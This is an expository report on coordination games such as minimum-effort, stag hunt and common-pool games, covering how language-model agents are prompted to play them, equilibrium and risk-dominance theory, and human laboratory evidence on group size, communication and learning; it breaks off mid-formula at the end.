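# Language-Model Agents in Minimum-Effort, Stag-Hunt and Common-Pool Games

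## What makes a game one of coordination

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do, and there is more than one way to match. Some matching outcomes may be better for everyone than others, but a group can settle on a poor one and stay there because no member gains by being the only one to switch. From about 1990, economists tested such games on people and saw large groups fall to the worst outcome, while fixed pairs often reached the best. Researchers now run the same games with language-model agents, which are language models that receive the rules and history of a game and return a choice each round.

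Much of this work uses one of three games. In a minimum-effort (or weakest-link) game, each player receives a reward set by the lowest effort in the group, minus a charge for their own effort. A stag hunt offers a safe choice (hare) and a choice with a higher reward (stag) that succeeds only if enough others, often all of them, also choose it. In a common-pool game, players take from a shared stock, so what one takes reduces what remains or regrows for everyone. Interest in these games is partly practical. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* that teams of agents increasingly do scientific work under shared limits such as computing time or credits, which requires coordination.

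### How an agent takes part in a game

A language model works from text, so its prompt has to describe the whole game. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, a standing prompt assigns the agent a player number and a group, sets out the rules and payoffs, and requires a reply in JSON, which a program can read. Each round, another message gives the round number, the total number of rounds, a summary of earlier rounds and the required answer format. A program collects the choices, calculates the payoffs and adds them to the history for the next round. Some set-ups let the agents exchange short messages before they choose. By default, two groups of five players played five rounds, and the researchers ran this set-up 50 times for each of 41 models.

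Other studies word the task differently. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a ten-round, two-player stag hunt with choices neutrally labeled F and J. Its prompt describes both players as human, sets the goal of maximizing one's own total earnings, and asks for a written thought alongside the action. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player stag hunt, which the prompt names, and gives personal score as the agent's sole objective. Each agent broadcasts a single word before choosing. These messages are cheap talk because sending one neither lowers an agent's score nor commits it to an action.

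In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) notes that the human subjects in the classic studies earned enough money to give them the preferences that the theory assumes. Points are worth nothing to a language-model agent, so a stated objective takes the place of payment. The standard prompt that Kumar and colleagues print does not tell the agent to maximize its score, and its minimum-effort version includes the remark that the best outcome for everyone is for all players to choose 10. An agent that chooses 10 may therefore have weighed the payoffs or simply followed the hint.

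The mix of models in a group also matters. A homogeneous group consists of copies of one model, and a mixed group combines different models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested both kinds in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game described below, by pairing each of 16 models with itself and with every other model, which gave 120 mixed pairs. Models that usually cooperated did so less when their partner was a model that did not. How a model plays with copies of itself therefore does not reliably predict how it will play with other models.

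Group size is the number of players whose choices affect one another's payoffs, which can differ from the size of a team. In Kumar and colleagues' minimum-effort game, agents belong to teams of five, but the payoff depends on the lowest effort among all ten players, so the group size is ten.

### A stag hunt with numbers

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or go after smaller game alone. The payoffs below are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and each cell shows what "you" receive.

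| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is the best available, given what the others have chosen. If both players hunt stag, either one would drop from 4 to 3 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If both hunt hare, a player who switched would drop from 3 to 0, so this is an equilibrium too. One of each is not, because both players would then wish they had chosen differently. (A further equilibrium exists in which the players randomize, but it plays little part in these experiments.)

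The outcome where both players hunt stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives each player a higher payoff than the other stable outcome. Hunting hare is the secure choice, meaning the one with the better worst case, because it always yields at least 3 while hunting stag can yield 0.

Risk dominance takes account of how likely the bad case is. If a player has no idea what the other will do and treats both choices as equally likely, stag has an average payoff of 2 and hare yields 3, so hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the other player hunts stag, stag is worth 4*p* and hare is worth 3, so a player must be more than 75% confident that the other will hunt stag before stag is the better bet. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the concept, compared what players would lose by deviating from each equilibrium. Leaving the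 stag equilibrium loses each player 1, and leaving the hare equilibrium loses each player 3. The products of these losses are 1 and 9, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. These two methods agree when there are two players. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that with more than two players, rival theories of which equilibrium to expect generally give different answers.

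Security and risk dominance can select different actions. If hare's payoff is 1 instead of 3, a player needs only a 25% chance that the other will choose stag for stag to be worthwhile. Stag is then both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but hare is still the secure choice. In *When and Why?*, a survey of the laboratory evidence, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) regard this as a weakness of using security to guide play, because it selects the safe action however low its payoff.

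Theorists disagree about whether sensible players should choose the payoff-dominant outcome. Van Damme and Carlsson credit Thomas Schelling with the argument that players know they would agree on stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. They do not find this wholly convincing, since it comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. In their counterexample, you are offered a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but you would need to be 90% sure the stranger will accept just to break even, and van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Harsanyi and Selten nonetheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their theory. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* objects that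 payoff dominance describes the choice of the better equilibrium without explaining why or how players arrive at it.

Coordination is difficult in these games because of strategic uncertainty, which means that players know the rules and payoffs but not what the others will choose. An agent that knew it was playing with exact copies of itself, and expected them to choose as it did, would have little reason to fear hunting stag alone. The prompts described above don't tell agents that they are playing with copies, and the one in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* states that the opponent is human.

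### From two levels of effort to many

The stag hunt and the minimum-effort game look different on the page but share a structure, and Crawford gives the simplest demonstration. Any number of players each choose effort 1 or effort 2. Each receives twice the lowest effort in the group and pays 1 for every unit of their own:

payoff = 2 × (lowest effort) − (own effort)

If everyone chooses 2, each player gets 4 − 2 = 2. A player who chooses 2 while someone else chooses 1 gets 2 − 2 = 0. A player who chooses 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 whatever the others do. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt in which stag pays 2 if all join and 0 otherwise, and hare always pays 1. With two players, neither choice risk-dominates the other, since stag is worthwhile only if the other player is more likely than not to join. Adding players makes high effort riskier.

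A full minimum-effort game has more effort levels. Kumar and colleagues use the same formula with efforts from 0 to 10. In the best-known version with human players, by the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, efforts ran from 1 to 7. Each player's payoff in dollars was 0.2 times the lowest effort, minus 0.1 times their own effort, plus 0.6, which keeps the same two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost.

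In these games, any effort level is an equilibrium if all agents choose it. Suppose all ten agents in the game of Kumar and colleagues choose 6, so that each earns 6. An agent that moves up to 7 loses one unit to the extra effort and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still 6. An agent that moves down to 5 saves one unit of effort but loses two, because the minimum falls to 5. The same reasoning holds at every level whenever a unit of minimum effort adds more to an agent's payoff than a unit of its own effort takes away. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* states this condition in general form for pairs. There are therefore eleven such equilibria, with payoffs from 0 to 10 per agent. The summary table in Kumar and colleagues lists only effort 0 under "Nash" because that column gives the risk-dominant equilibrium, but all ten agents choosing 10 is also a Nash equilibrium, and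 each agent then earns 10 instead of 0.

Crawford compares this kind of game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until a quorum is present. Everyone would like to start on time, but no one wants to wait, so each person tries to arrive just when the quorum will be complete. A minimum-effort game corresponds to a quorum of 100%. The stag hunt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* has this strict form. If all four players hunt stag, each earns 10. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters earn 0 and the hare hunters earn 3. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) mentions other versions that need only a critical mass of stag hunters. These are still stag hunts, but they are not minimum-effort games, because one player choosing hare need not spoil the result.

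### Telling coordination from a social dilemma

Coordination games are easy to confuse with social dilemmas, in which the group gains if everyone cooperates but each member gains by not cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case for two players. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both do worse than if they had cooperated.

When everyone else cooperates, a player does best by cooperating too in a coordination game, but by defecting in a social dilemma. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* gives useful names to the payoff differences involved. "Greed" is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator compared with cooperating in return, and "fear" is the loss from cooperating alone compared with neither player cooperating. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt tabulated above, greed is 3 − 4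 = −1 and fear is 3 − 0 = 3, so a player's only reason to hunt hare is doubt about whether the partner will hunt stag.

The payoffs in Kumar and colleagues allow the same test on three games.

| Game | What everyone else does | Payoff for joining in | Payoff for holding out | Does joining in pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | Chooses effort 10 | 10 | 9 at effort 9; 0 at effort 0 | Yes |
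| Public goods | Puts all 10 tokens in the group pool | 20 | 26 for keeping all 10 | No |
| Common pool | Takes nothing | 30 | 37 for taking 10 | No, with these payoffs |

In the public goods game, each player chooses how many of ten tokens to keep and how many to contribute to shared pools. The group pool doubles what it receives and splits it equally among five members, so a contributed token returns only 0.4 to the contributor, while a kept token is worth 1. This is true whatever the others do, so keeping everything is the only equilibrium, even though each player would earn 20 if everyone contributed everything and only 10 if everyone kept everything. (One version of the prompt gives the group eight members, which would lower the return to 0.25 and leave the equilibrium unchanged.)

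Making payoffs depend on the smallest contribution instead of the sum of contributions is enough to turn a dilemma into a coordination game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* tested people in a public goods game and a weakest-link game under nearly identical procedures. In the weakest-link game, each of four players had 50 units, kept whatever they did not contribute, and received twice the smallest contribution. If the other three give 50, a player earns 100 by giving 50 and 50 by giving nothing, so contributing is the better choice.

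Whether a common-pool game is one of coordination depends on its payoffs. In the design of Kumar and colleagues, ten players share a pool of 100 tokens, each may take up to 10, and whatever remains triples and is split equally. A player gets back 0.3 tokens for each token they leave and 1 for each token they take, so this is a social dilemma. If the pool regrew only when nobody took anything, the game would be a stag hunt. A player would earn 30 by restraint and 10 by taking the maximum if everyone else held back. If others were taking, restraint would earn nothing and taking the maximum would still earn 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a comparable case, a lake that a single polluter would spoil.

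That example also shows why a coordination game needs a second property, that the low choice is the best reply when others choose low. If a token left in the pool returned more than 1 to the player who left it, regardless of what others did, restraint would always be the best choice and the players would have nothing to coordinate.

The test applies to a single round. When a game repeats, an agent may give up points now in the hope of influencing later play, so cooperation in a repeated dilemma does not show that the underlying game was one of coordination. Published labels are not a reliable guide, and it is safer to check the payoffs. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* also calls its weakest-link game a social dilemma, and *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* defines social dilemmas without requiring greed to be positive.

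### Two meanings of coordination failure

Devetag and Ortmann distinguish two uses of "coordination failure". It can mean that players fail to reach any equilibrium, as when one member of a pair chooses effort 10 and the other chooses 0, or that they fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. This report follows Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in using the second sense: a group settles on a stable outcome that is worse for all its members than another stable outcome. Ten agents who all choose effort 0 have failed in this sense, even though their choices match. The definition excludes ten agents who all keep their tokens in a public goods game, because full contribution was never an equilibrium.

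Average effort, the main measure Kumar and colleagues report for their minimum-effort game, is not enough on its own to tell which of these things has happened. An average of 5 could come from ten agents who all chose 5 and earned 5 each, or from five agents who chose 10 and five who chose 0. In the second case, the lowest effort is 0, the high-effort agents lose 10 points each, and the group is not at an equilibrium.

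## How coordination failed in large human groups

The minimum-effort game owes its reputation to Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put undergraduates at Texas A&M University into seven groups of 14 to 16, and each group played ten rounds. In every round, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7, and nobody could talk before or during play. The researchers then announced the lowest choice in the group and, in most sessions, nothing else. The payoff formula given earlier produces a table of dollar amounts, part of which is shown here:

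| Your effort | Minimum is 7 | Minimum is 4 | Minimum is 2 | Minimum is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **2** | – | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **1** | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Ten rounds with everyone at 7 would have earned each person $13, against $7 with everyone at 1.

Most people started with high choices. The counts below come from Wang's (2024) *Coordination*, lecture slides that reproduce figures from Colin Camerer's textbook on behavioral game theory. They cover all seven groups (107 people), but the first column is missing one choice.

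| Effort chosen | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 34 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 37 | 77 |

Only two people chose 1 in the first round, and about 31% chose 7. But a group's minimum depends on its most cautious member, and people who chose above the minimum then moved down toward it. Weber (2006) notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that after the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72% of participants were choosing 1. The eight people who chose 7 in that round earned 10 cents each, while those who chose 1 earned 70 cents.

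In a few sessions the researchers announced everyone's choices instead of just the minimum, but the groups still failed to coordinate. Crawford (1991) concludes in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the extra information made little difference, while Wang describes it as speeding up the fall in effort.

### Costless effort, fixed pairs and random pairs

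To test whether participants had failed to see that 7 was the best outcome, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil removed the charge for effort, which left a payoff of 0.2 times the minimum plus 0.6. Choosing 7 then cost nothing, whatever the others did. According to Crawford, 84% of participants chose 7 immediately and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. Even so, by Devetag and Ortmann's count, only four of six groups reached the efficient outcome. A handful of participants choosing below 7 was enough to keep the other two groups from reaching it.

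The researchers then restored the charge for the same groups. Choices fell again, faster than before, and within five rounds 84% of participants were choosing 1. Since the same people had moved to 7 when effort was free, Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty rather than confusion about incentives.

Some of the participants went on to play in pairs with the same payoff table, including the charge for effort. In one version, each pair stayed together. Of these 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the efficient outcome, and within seven rounds about 90% of the people in them were choosing 7. Only nine of the 24 people whose choices Wang tabulates started at 7, and eight started at 1. Those who started at 7 often kept choosing it for a couple of rounds until their partner did too.

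In the other version, each person played with a new partner every round. About 37% chose 7 in the first round, close to the share in the large groups, but choices did not rise after that. Wang reports that they fell to 1, while Crawford, who later fitted learning models to the data, found that they drifted without a clear trend. Crawford's account is probably safer to rely on, but in either case people in random pairs did much worse than those in fixed pairs.

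### Separating group size from repeated contact

The fixed pairs in this experiment differed from the large groups in two ways: fewer people might choose low effort, and each person had a single partner whom they could influence by persisting. Summaries often use this comparison as evidence that group size decides the outcome, but it cannot separate the two effects.

In a fixed pair, you can gain by choosing a high number if it leads your partner to move up. Suppose your partner chooses 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs you 60 cents that round, because you earn $0.10 instead of $0.70. If your partner then moves up to 7, you both earn $1.30, 60 cents more than at 1, so one round together at 7 recovers your loss. In a group of 15, giving up the same 60 cents gains you nothing unless all 14 others move up. Crawford observes that the fixed pairs were the only treatment in which people seemed to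 choose in order to influence what others did later. In the other treatments, they used the history of play mainly to predict what others would do.

When pairs are rematched at random instead of staying fixed, the group size is still two, but most of the successful coordination disappears. Devetag and Ortmann describe a similar result from a two-player stag hunt by Clark and Sefton, in which the prospect of meeting the same person again was enough to make people more willing to choose stag. In the first round, before anyone had any history to go on, 60% of people with a fixed partner chose stag, compared with 30% of those who knew their partners would change.

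Group size still seems to matter, since effort did not fall in the random pairs as it did in the large groups. In a large group, one person choosing an effort of 1 lowers everyone's payoff. In random pairs, that person affects only one partner each round, and Crawford shows that, with these payoffs, the best choice is the population's median effort. But this comparison is also confounded, because the large groups kept the same members throughout while the random pairs changed.

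A better test keeps each group together and compares groups of different sizes. Weber collected results from several studies that used versions of the same game with seven effort levels, and recorded each group's minimum effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
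| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the decline comes from adding a third person. The remaining groups of three were spread over the intermediate effort levels, so a group of three could still end at high or low effort, while groups of six or more almost always ended at the lowest. The rows of the table combine different experimenters and participants, and some include very few groups. Even so, differences between the laboratories would have to be large to explain such a steep decline, and the table supports an effect of group size better than the 1990 experiment does alone.

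The effect of group size depends on the rule that turns choices into payoffs. In a 1991 experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil based payoffs on the group's median effort, with a penalty for being far from it. Groups of nine settled on the median from the first round, which was usually inefficient. In one version, each person played in a group of nine and a group of 27 at the same time, and Crawford reports that the results did not differ significantly from those of people who played only in groups of nine. A single cautious person cannot drag down a median. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin later compared groups of five and seven under two rules, one stricter than the other. Devetag and Ortmann report that people's first choices responded more strongly to the rule than to group size.

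### Groups of ten and groups of eighty

Most of these "large" groups had no more than 16 members. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (2020; published version 2023), Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues tested whether results from such groups hold in much larger ones. They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, recruited 1,246 people, and compared groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90.

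The game was a bank run. In each of 50 rounds, everyone had one unit on deposit and chose to withdraw it or wait. With *N* depositors, of whom *e* withdraw, the payoffs were:

withdraw: *r*, or an equal share *N*/*e* if the bank cannot pay everyone *r*

wait: 2 × (*N* − *er*) / (*N* − *e*), or 0 if the bank has run out

Each person gets 2 if everyone waits and 1 if everyone withdraws. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the game has the structure of a stag hunt, with waiting equivalent to hunting stag. But one person's deviation from waiting harms the others far less than a low choice does in a minimum-effort game. In a bank of ten with *r* at 1.54, one withdrawal reduces the payoff for waiting only from 2 to 1.88.

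The researchers used two values of *r*. At 1.54, waiting pays better only while fewer than 30% of depositors withdraw. At 1.33, waiting pays better until 50% withdraw, so it is less risky. These thresholds are shares of the group, so they are the same for ten depositors as for eighty. Arifovic and colleagues considered seven theoretical criteria for choosing between the two equilibria, and none predicted a difference between the group sizes.

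Before each round, participants also saw a forecast of many or few withdrawals. The forecasts were random, and the instructions made clear that the experimenters knew no more than the participants about what would happen. A group could still use the forecasts to coordinate, with everyone withdrawing after one forecast and waiting after the other. The table shows where the groups ended up. A group counts as settled if at least 80% of its members followed the same strategy over the last ten rounds.

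| Version | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier, forecasts independent from round to round | 3 withdrew, 1 waited, 2 followed the forecasts | All 4 withdrew |
| Riskier, forecasts that tended to persist | 2 withdrew, 4 waited | All 4 withdrew |
| Safer, forecasts that tended to persist | All 6 waited | All 4 waited |

In the riskier versions, all eight of the large groups ended in a run, compared with five of the twelve small ones. The results from groups of ten alone would have suggested a mixture of outcomes at any size. In the safer version, size made no difference, and more than 75 people coordinated on waiting without communicating. Large groups do not always fail, but they did here when the better outcome was risky enough.

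Small and large groups began with similar withdrawal rates. In the riskier version with independent forecasts, 68% of people in small groups and 64% in large ones withdrew in the first paid round. With persistent forecasts, the figures were 23% and 31%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The groups diverged in the next round, when 18% of people in large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10% in small groups. After that, behavior in the large groups barely changed, while small groups sometimes shifted from one outcome to the other and a few recovered from a bad start.

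Arifovic and colleagues suggest two reasons but say they cannot tell from their experiment which is right. The first is that people may feel less sure of what eighty others will do. In a questionnaire after the riskier versions, between 16% and 22% of people in large groups described a strategy of withdrawing first because it was safer, while hardly anyone in a small group did. The second is that each person has less influence in a large group. One person is a tenth of a small group and can sometimes tip it across the 30% line, but is only about a hundredth of a large one. Members of fixed pairs in the minimum-effort game had the same advantage as members of small groups here. With only four large groups in each version, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain eight runs out of eight when most of the small groups avoided one.

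A later experiment, *Coordination Failure in Experimental Banks of Different Sizes*, found that group size mattered even when the groups changed over time and people could not count on keeping the same partners. It compared banks of five, seven and ten depositors. About 40% of people withdrew at the start in banks of every size. The banks of seven and ten then converged on a run, while the banks of five followed a less clear path. Withdrawals were on average 12% higher in the large banks than in the small ones.

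The minimum-effort results do not establish a general law about large groups. In their review of earlier work, Arifovic and colleagues cite two studies of other games. Heinemann and colleagues found no effect of size among groups of 4, 7 and 10 in another class of coordination game. Weimann and colleagues found no significant difference in contributions to a public good between small groups and groups of 60 or 100, provided the benefit of contributing was noticeable enough.

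### Whether failure is the exception

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed the 1990 study and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They do not dispute the original result, and they list several teams that reproduced the collapse with 6 to 14 players. But they argue that the collapse requires a demanding combination of conditions, including a strict minimum rule, costly effort, few rounds and no communication, and that relaxing almost any one of them improves coordination. They add that most of these changes also make the laboratory more like everyday life, where people can usually talk and watch one another.

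The first part of this argument is well supported, but the second is less so, because showing that groups can avoid failure in many ways does not show how often real groups use them. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that a conclusive answer would need experiments calibrated with data from real settings, which hardly existed when they wrote. Many of the successes they cite also come from pairs, so it matters how many people each remedy has worked for.

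The clearest evidence that communication helps coordination comes from a two-player stag hunt by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, in which partners changed from round to round. Players earned 1,000 points each if both hunted stag, a lone stag hunter earned nothing, and a hare hunter always earned 800. Without messages, both players chose hare in 97% of the later plays and no pair hunted stag, according to the figures in Wang. When one player could send a message about their intended choice, both hunted stag 53% of the time. When both could send one, they both hunted stag 91% of the time.

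Messages work less well when people have a reason to mislead. Robert Aumann pointed out that if a hare hunter earns more when the other player hunts stag, then even players who plan to hunt hare want their partner to hunt stag. A promise to hunt stag is then weak evidence of what the sender will do. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested this by changing the payoff for hare to 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 if the partner also hunted hare. Devetag and Ortmann report that messages helped less than they did when hare always paid 800, which supported Aumann's argument.

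The evidence on whether communication helps larger groups coordinate is mixed. Blume and Ortmann let players of the 1990 minimum-effort game announce their intended effort, and found that this quickly led groups to the efficient outcome. But Weber cites two studies in which large groups struggled to coordinate even when they could communicate. What players could say may explain some of the difference, since Devetag and Ortmann find that a message's content affects how well it works.

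People can also communicate by what they give up. In another version of the stag hunt, one player could end the game before it started and take a sure payoff for both. When that payoff was 900, players who turned it down had good reason to plan on stag, since hare would pay only 800. Both players hunted stag in 77% of the plays that went ahead. When the sure payoff was 700, turning it down was consistent with either choice, and no pair hunted stag. Players in a larger group can send the same kind of signal by bidding in an auction. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had 18 people bid for nine places in the median-effort game. Crawford reports that all eight groups bid the price up to a level they could recover only at the efficient outcome, and then reached that outcome within three to five rounds. Without the auction, all six groups had settled on less efficient outcomes.

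**Incentives and experience.** Raising the reward for coordinating can help a group that has already failed. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups settle into a poor outcome under low rewards, then increased the benefit of coordinating. Coordination improved, but large increases worked no better than small ones. This suggests part of the effect came from the change itself, which gave everyone a reason to expect the others to try again. Lowering the cost of effort also helps, as does giving people more rounds in which experimenting costs little.

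Experience can help too, if it is varied enough. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had people in cohorts of eight play 75 stag hunts, with a different payoff for hare each time and the labels of the choices scrambled. Hare was risk-dominant in the rounds where it paid more than half as much as successful stag hunting. In those rounds, the share of stag choices rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to about 90% in the last ten. Devetag and Ortmann consider this result dramatically at odds with the view that failure is common. But the players still met in pairs, so we cannot tell from this whether a group of fifteen would also learn to choose stag.

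**Slow growth.** Weber asked why large firms can coordinate when large groups in the laboratory cannot, and suggested that most of these firms started small. In his experiment, groups of 12 students played the minimum-effort game with seven effort levels and slightly lower payoffs. In five control sessions, all 12 played together from the start. In the growth sessions, two people played alone for several rounds, and others joined on a schedule that everyone knew in advance until all 12 were playing. In some growth sessions, the newcomers had seen the minimum effort in every earlier round. In others, they had waited in another room and had not seen any of the results.

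No control group kept its minimum above 1. Several of the groups that grew with informed newcomers did, and some kept it at 7, the maximum, at full size. Growth failed completely when the newcomers had not seen the group's history. Besides the group starting small, the newcomers therefore had to know that it had succeeded, and the existing members had to know that the newcomers knew. Even then, only some groups stayed coordinated, so slow growth makes success possible but not certain at a size where it otherwise almost never occurs.

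In minimum-effort games, the largest groups to succeed were those whose members could choose whom to play with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel studied three groups of 24, and Arifovic and colleagues cite them as showing that such groups can reach efficient outcomes. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let people leave their groups and let groups merge. Large, efficient groups came to dominate in most of their communities. These grew from small groups whose members had established a norm of maximum effort and enough trust not to panic when someone occasionally chose low effort. Initial doubters eventually adopted the norm. The game also paid more to larger groups, which gave people a reason to accept the added risk of letting others in.

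## Why adding players makes high effort riskier

In a minimum-effort game, players can't be sure what the others will do, and a player's high effort is wasted if anyone else chooses less. If the players choose independently and none is certain to choose high effort, each added player lowers the chance that everyone will choose it. Crawford makes this argument in a footnote and adds that pessimism about large groups is self-fulfilling, because people who expect the group to fail choose low effort and so make it fail.

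The conclusion is weaker if any of these premises changes, for example if payoffs depend on the median effort or players can talk first. Independence is the most doubtful premise for language-model agents, because a group may consist of copies of one model.

### When effort 7 is the better bet

With the payoffs that Van Huyck and colleagues used in 1990, effort 1 always earns $0.70. Effort 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1. Suppose for now that these are the only two choices, and let *q* be the chance that all the others choose 7. Effort 7 is then worth

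1.30*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.10 + 1.20*q*

which exceeds 0.70 only if *q* is above one half.

The same threshold applies with all seven effort levels. Moving from 6 to 7 costs a player 10 cents and returns 20 cents only if all the others choose 7, so the move pays if the chance that they all do is above one half. Moving from 3 to 4 pays if everyone else is more likely than not to choose at least 4. The best choice is therefore the highest effort that all the others are more likely than not to match or exceed.

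If each of the other *n* − 1 players independently chooses 7 with probability *p*, the chance that they all do is *p* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. Effort 7 is the better bet only if

*p*ⁿ⁻¹ > 0.5

The table shows how the required *p* rises with group size. It also gives the chance that at least one player errs if everyone intends to choose 7 but each errs 2% of the time. The last column gives the best effort for someone whose fellow players choose as people did in the first round of the 1990 experiment.

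| Players | Required *p* | Chance of at least one slip | Best effort against the 1990 first-round choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 6% | 5 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 11% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 18% | 3 |
| 16 | 0.955 | 28% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 87% | 1 |

The last column assumes that each individual behaves the same way at every group size. Only seven of the 106 recorded first-round choices were 1 or 2, but someone who knew this and had to play with 15 people who chose with these frequencies could do no better than choose 2.

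Slips can make high effort a poor choice even when every player intends to choose it. With a 2% error rate, effort 7 remains the better choice in groups of up to 35 players, but in larger groups the chance that all the others choose 7 is below one half. *p* can also fall as the group grows, because each player knows that the others face the same calculation and may trust them less.

### Theories that predict an effect of size

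Nash equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect large groups to do worse. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) point out that adding players leaves the pure-strategy equilibria unchanged, since any common effort is still stable. To predict which one players will reach, they use the game's "potential", a function that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player changes effort. If a unit of the minimum is worth 1 and a unit of effort costs *c*, the potential is the minimum less everyone's effort costs. When all *n* players choose effort *e*, this comes to

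*e* − *nce* = *e*(1 − *nc*)

The potential is greatest at the highest effort if *nc* is below 1 and at the lowest effort if *nc* is above 1. In the 1990 game, *c* is one half, so *nc* is exactly 1 for a pair and between 7 and 8 for the large groups. Goeree and Holt call these values rather extreme and suggest they may explain why effort shifted so far. By this criterion, a group of 15 should reach high effort only if a unit of effort costs less than a fifteenth of the return from raising the minimum by one unit.

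In one experiment, randomly matched pairs played with an effort cost *c* of one quarter in some sessions and three quarters in others. Efforts began at similar levels, but by the fifth round they were clearly lower in the high-cost sessions. A change in cost can therefore change what people do even when it leaves the equilibria unchanged, as the potential predicts. Because the experiment compared only pairs, it does not test the effect of group size.

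Risk dominance also predicts that group size matters, but only under some assumptions about how players see one another. Van Damme and Carlsson analyze a stag hunt with *n* players in which stag pays 1 if everyone joins and hare always pays *x*. In Harsanyi and Selten's method, an outside observer expects each player to hunt stag with probability 1 − *x*, independently of the others. Stag is risk-dominant if the chance that all the others hunt it, (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹, exceeds *x*. Hare must therefore pay less than 0.5 with two players, about 0.18 with ten and about 0.13 with sixteen, and this limit approaches zero as the group grows.

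The economist Werner Güth proposed a rule in which each player treats all the others as making the same choice. This reduces the game to two players, so the limit stays at 0.5 for any group size. Van Damme and Carlsson find this somewhat counterintuitive, and Güth acknowledged that the rule might miss some strategic aspects of the game. The assumption that the others all choose alike is more plausible for copies of one language model than for a group of students.

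### How scattered choices pull a group down

The calculations so far concern a single round. Crawford's learning model explains how a group can start with fairly high choices and end at the bottom. In the first round, people's efforts are scattered around an average. After that, each person adjusts according to the rule

new effort = *β* × (last minimum) + (1 − *β*) × (own last effort) + shock

*β* measures how strongly people respond to the announced minimum. The shock is a random amount that differs from person to person. It represents strategic uncertainty, meaning that people who see the same announcement draw different conclusions from it. For the large groups in the 1990 experiment, Crawford estimates a starting average of 5.45 and a *β* of 0.25. With that *β*, someone who chose 7 and then learned that the minimum was 3 would, on average, move to 6.

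Without shocks after the first round, the minimum would never fall. Everyone above it would move toward it without passing it, so a group of any size would settle at its first-round minimum. But the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it could have. With shocks, some people overshoot and choose less than the last minimum. A shock that raises one person's choice usually doesn't change the minimum, but one person who overshoots downward lowers it for everyone. The others then move toward the new minimum, and someone may overshoot again. This is more likely in a larger group because there are more people who might overshoot.

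Crawford summarizes the result in an approximate formula for the average effort on which a group settles:

starting average + *μ* × *β* × *S*

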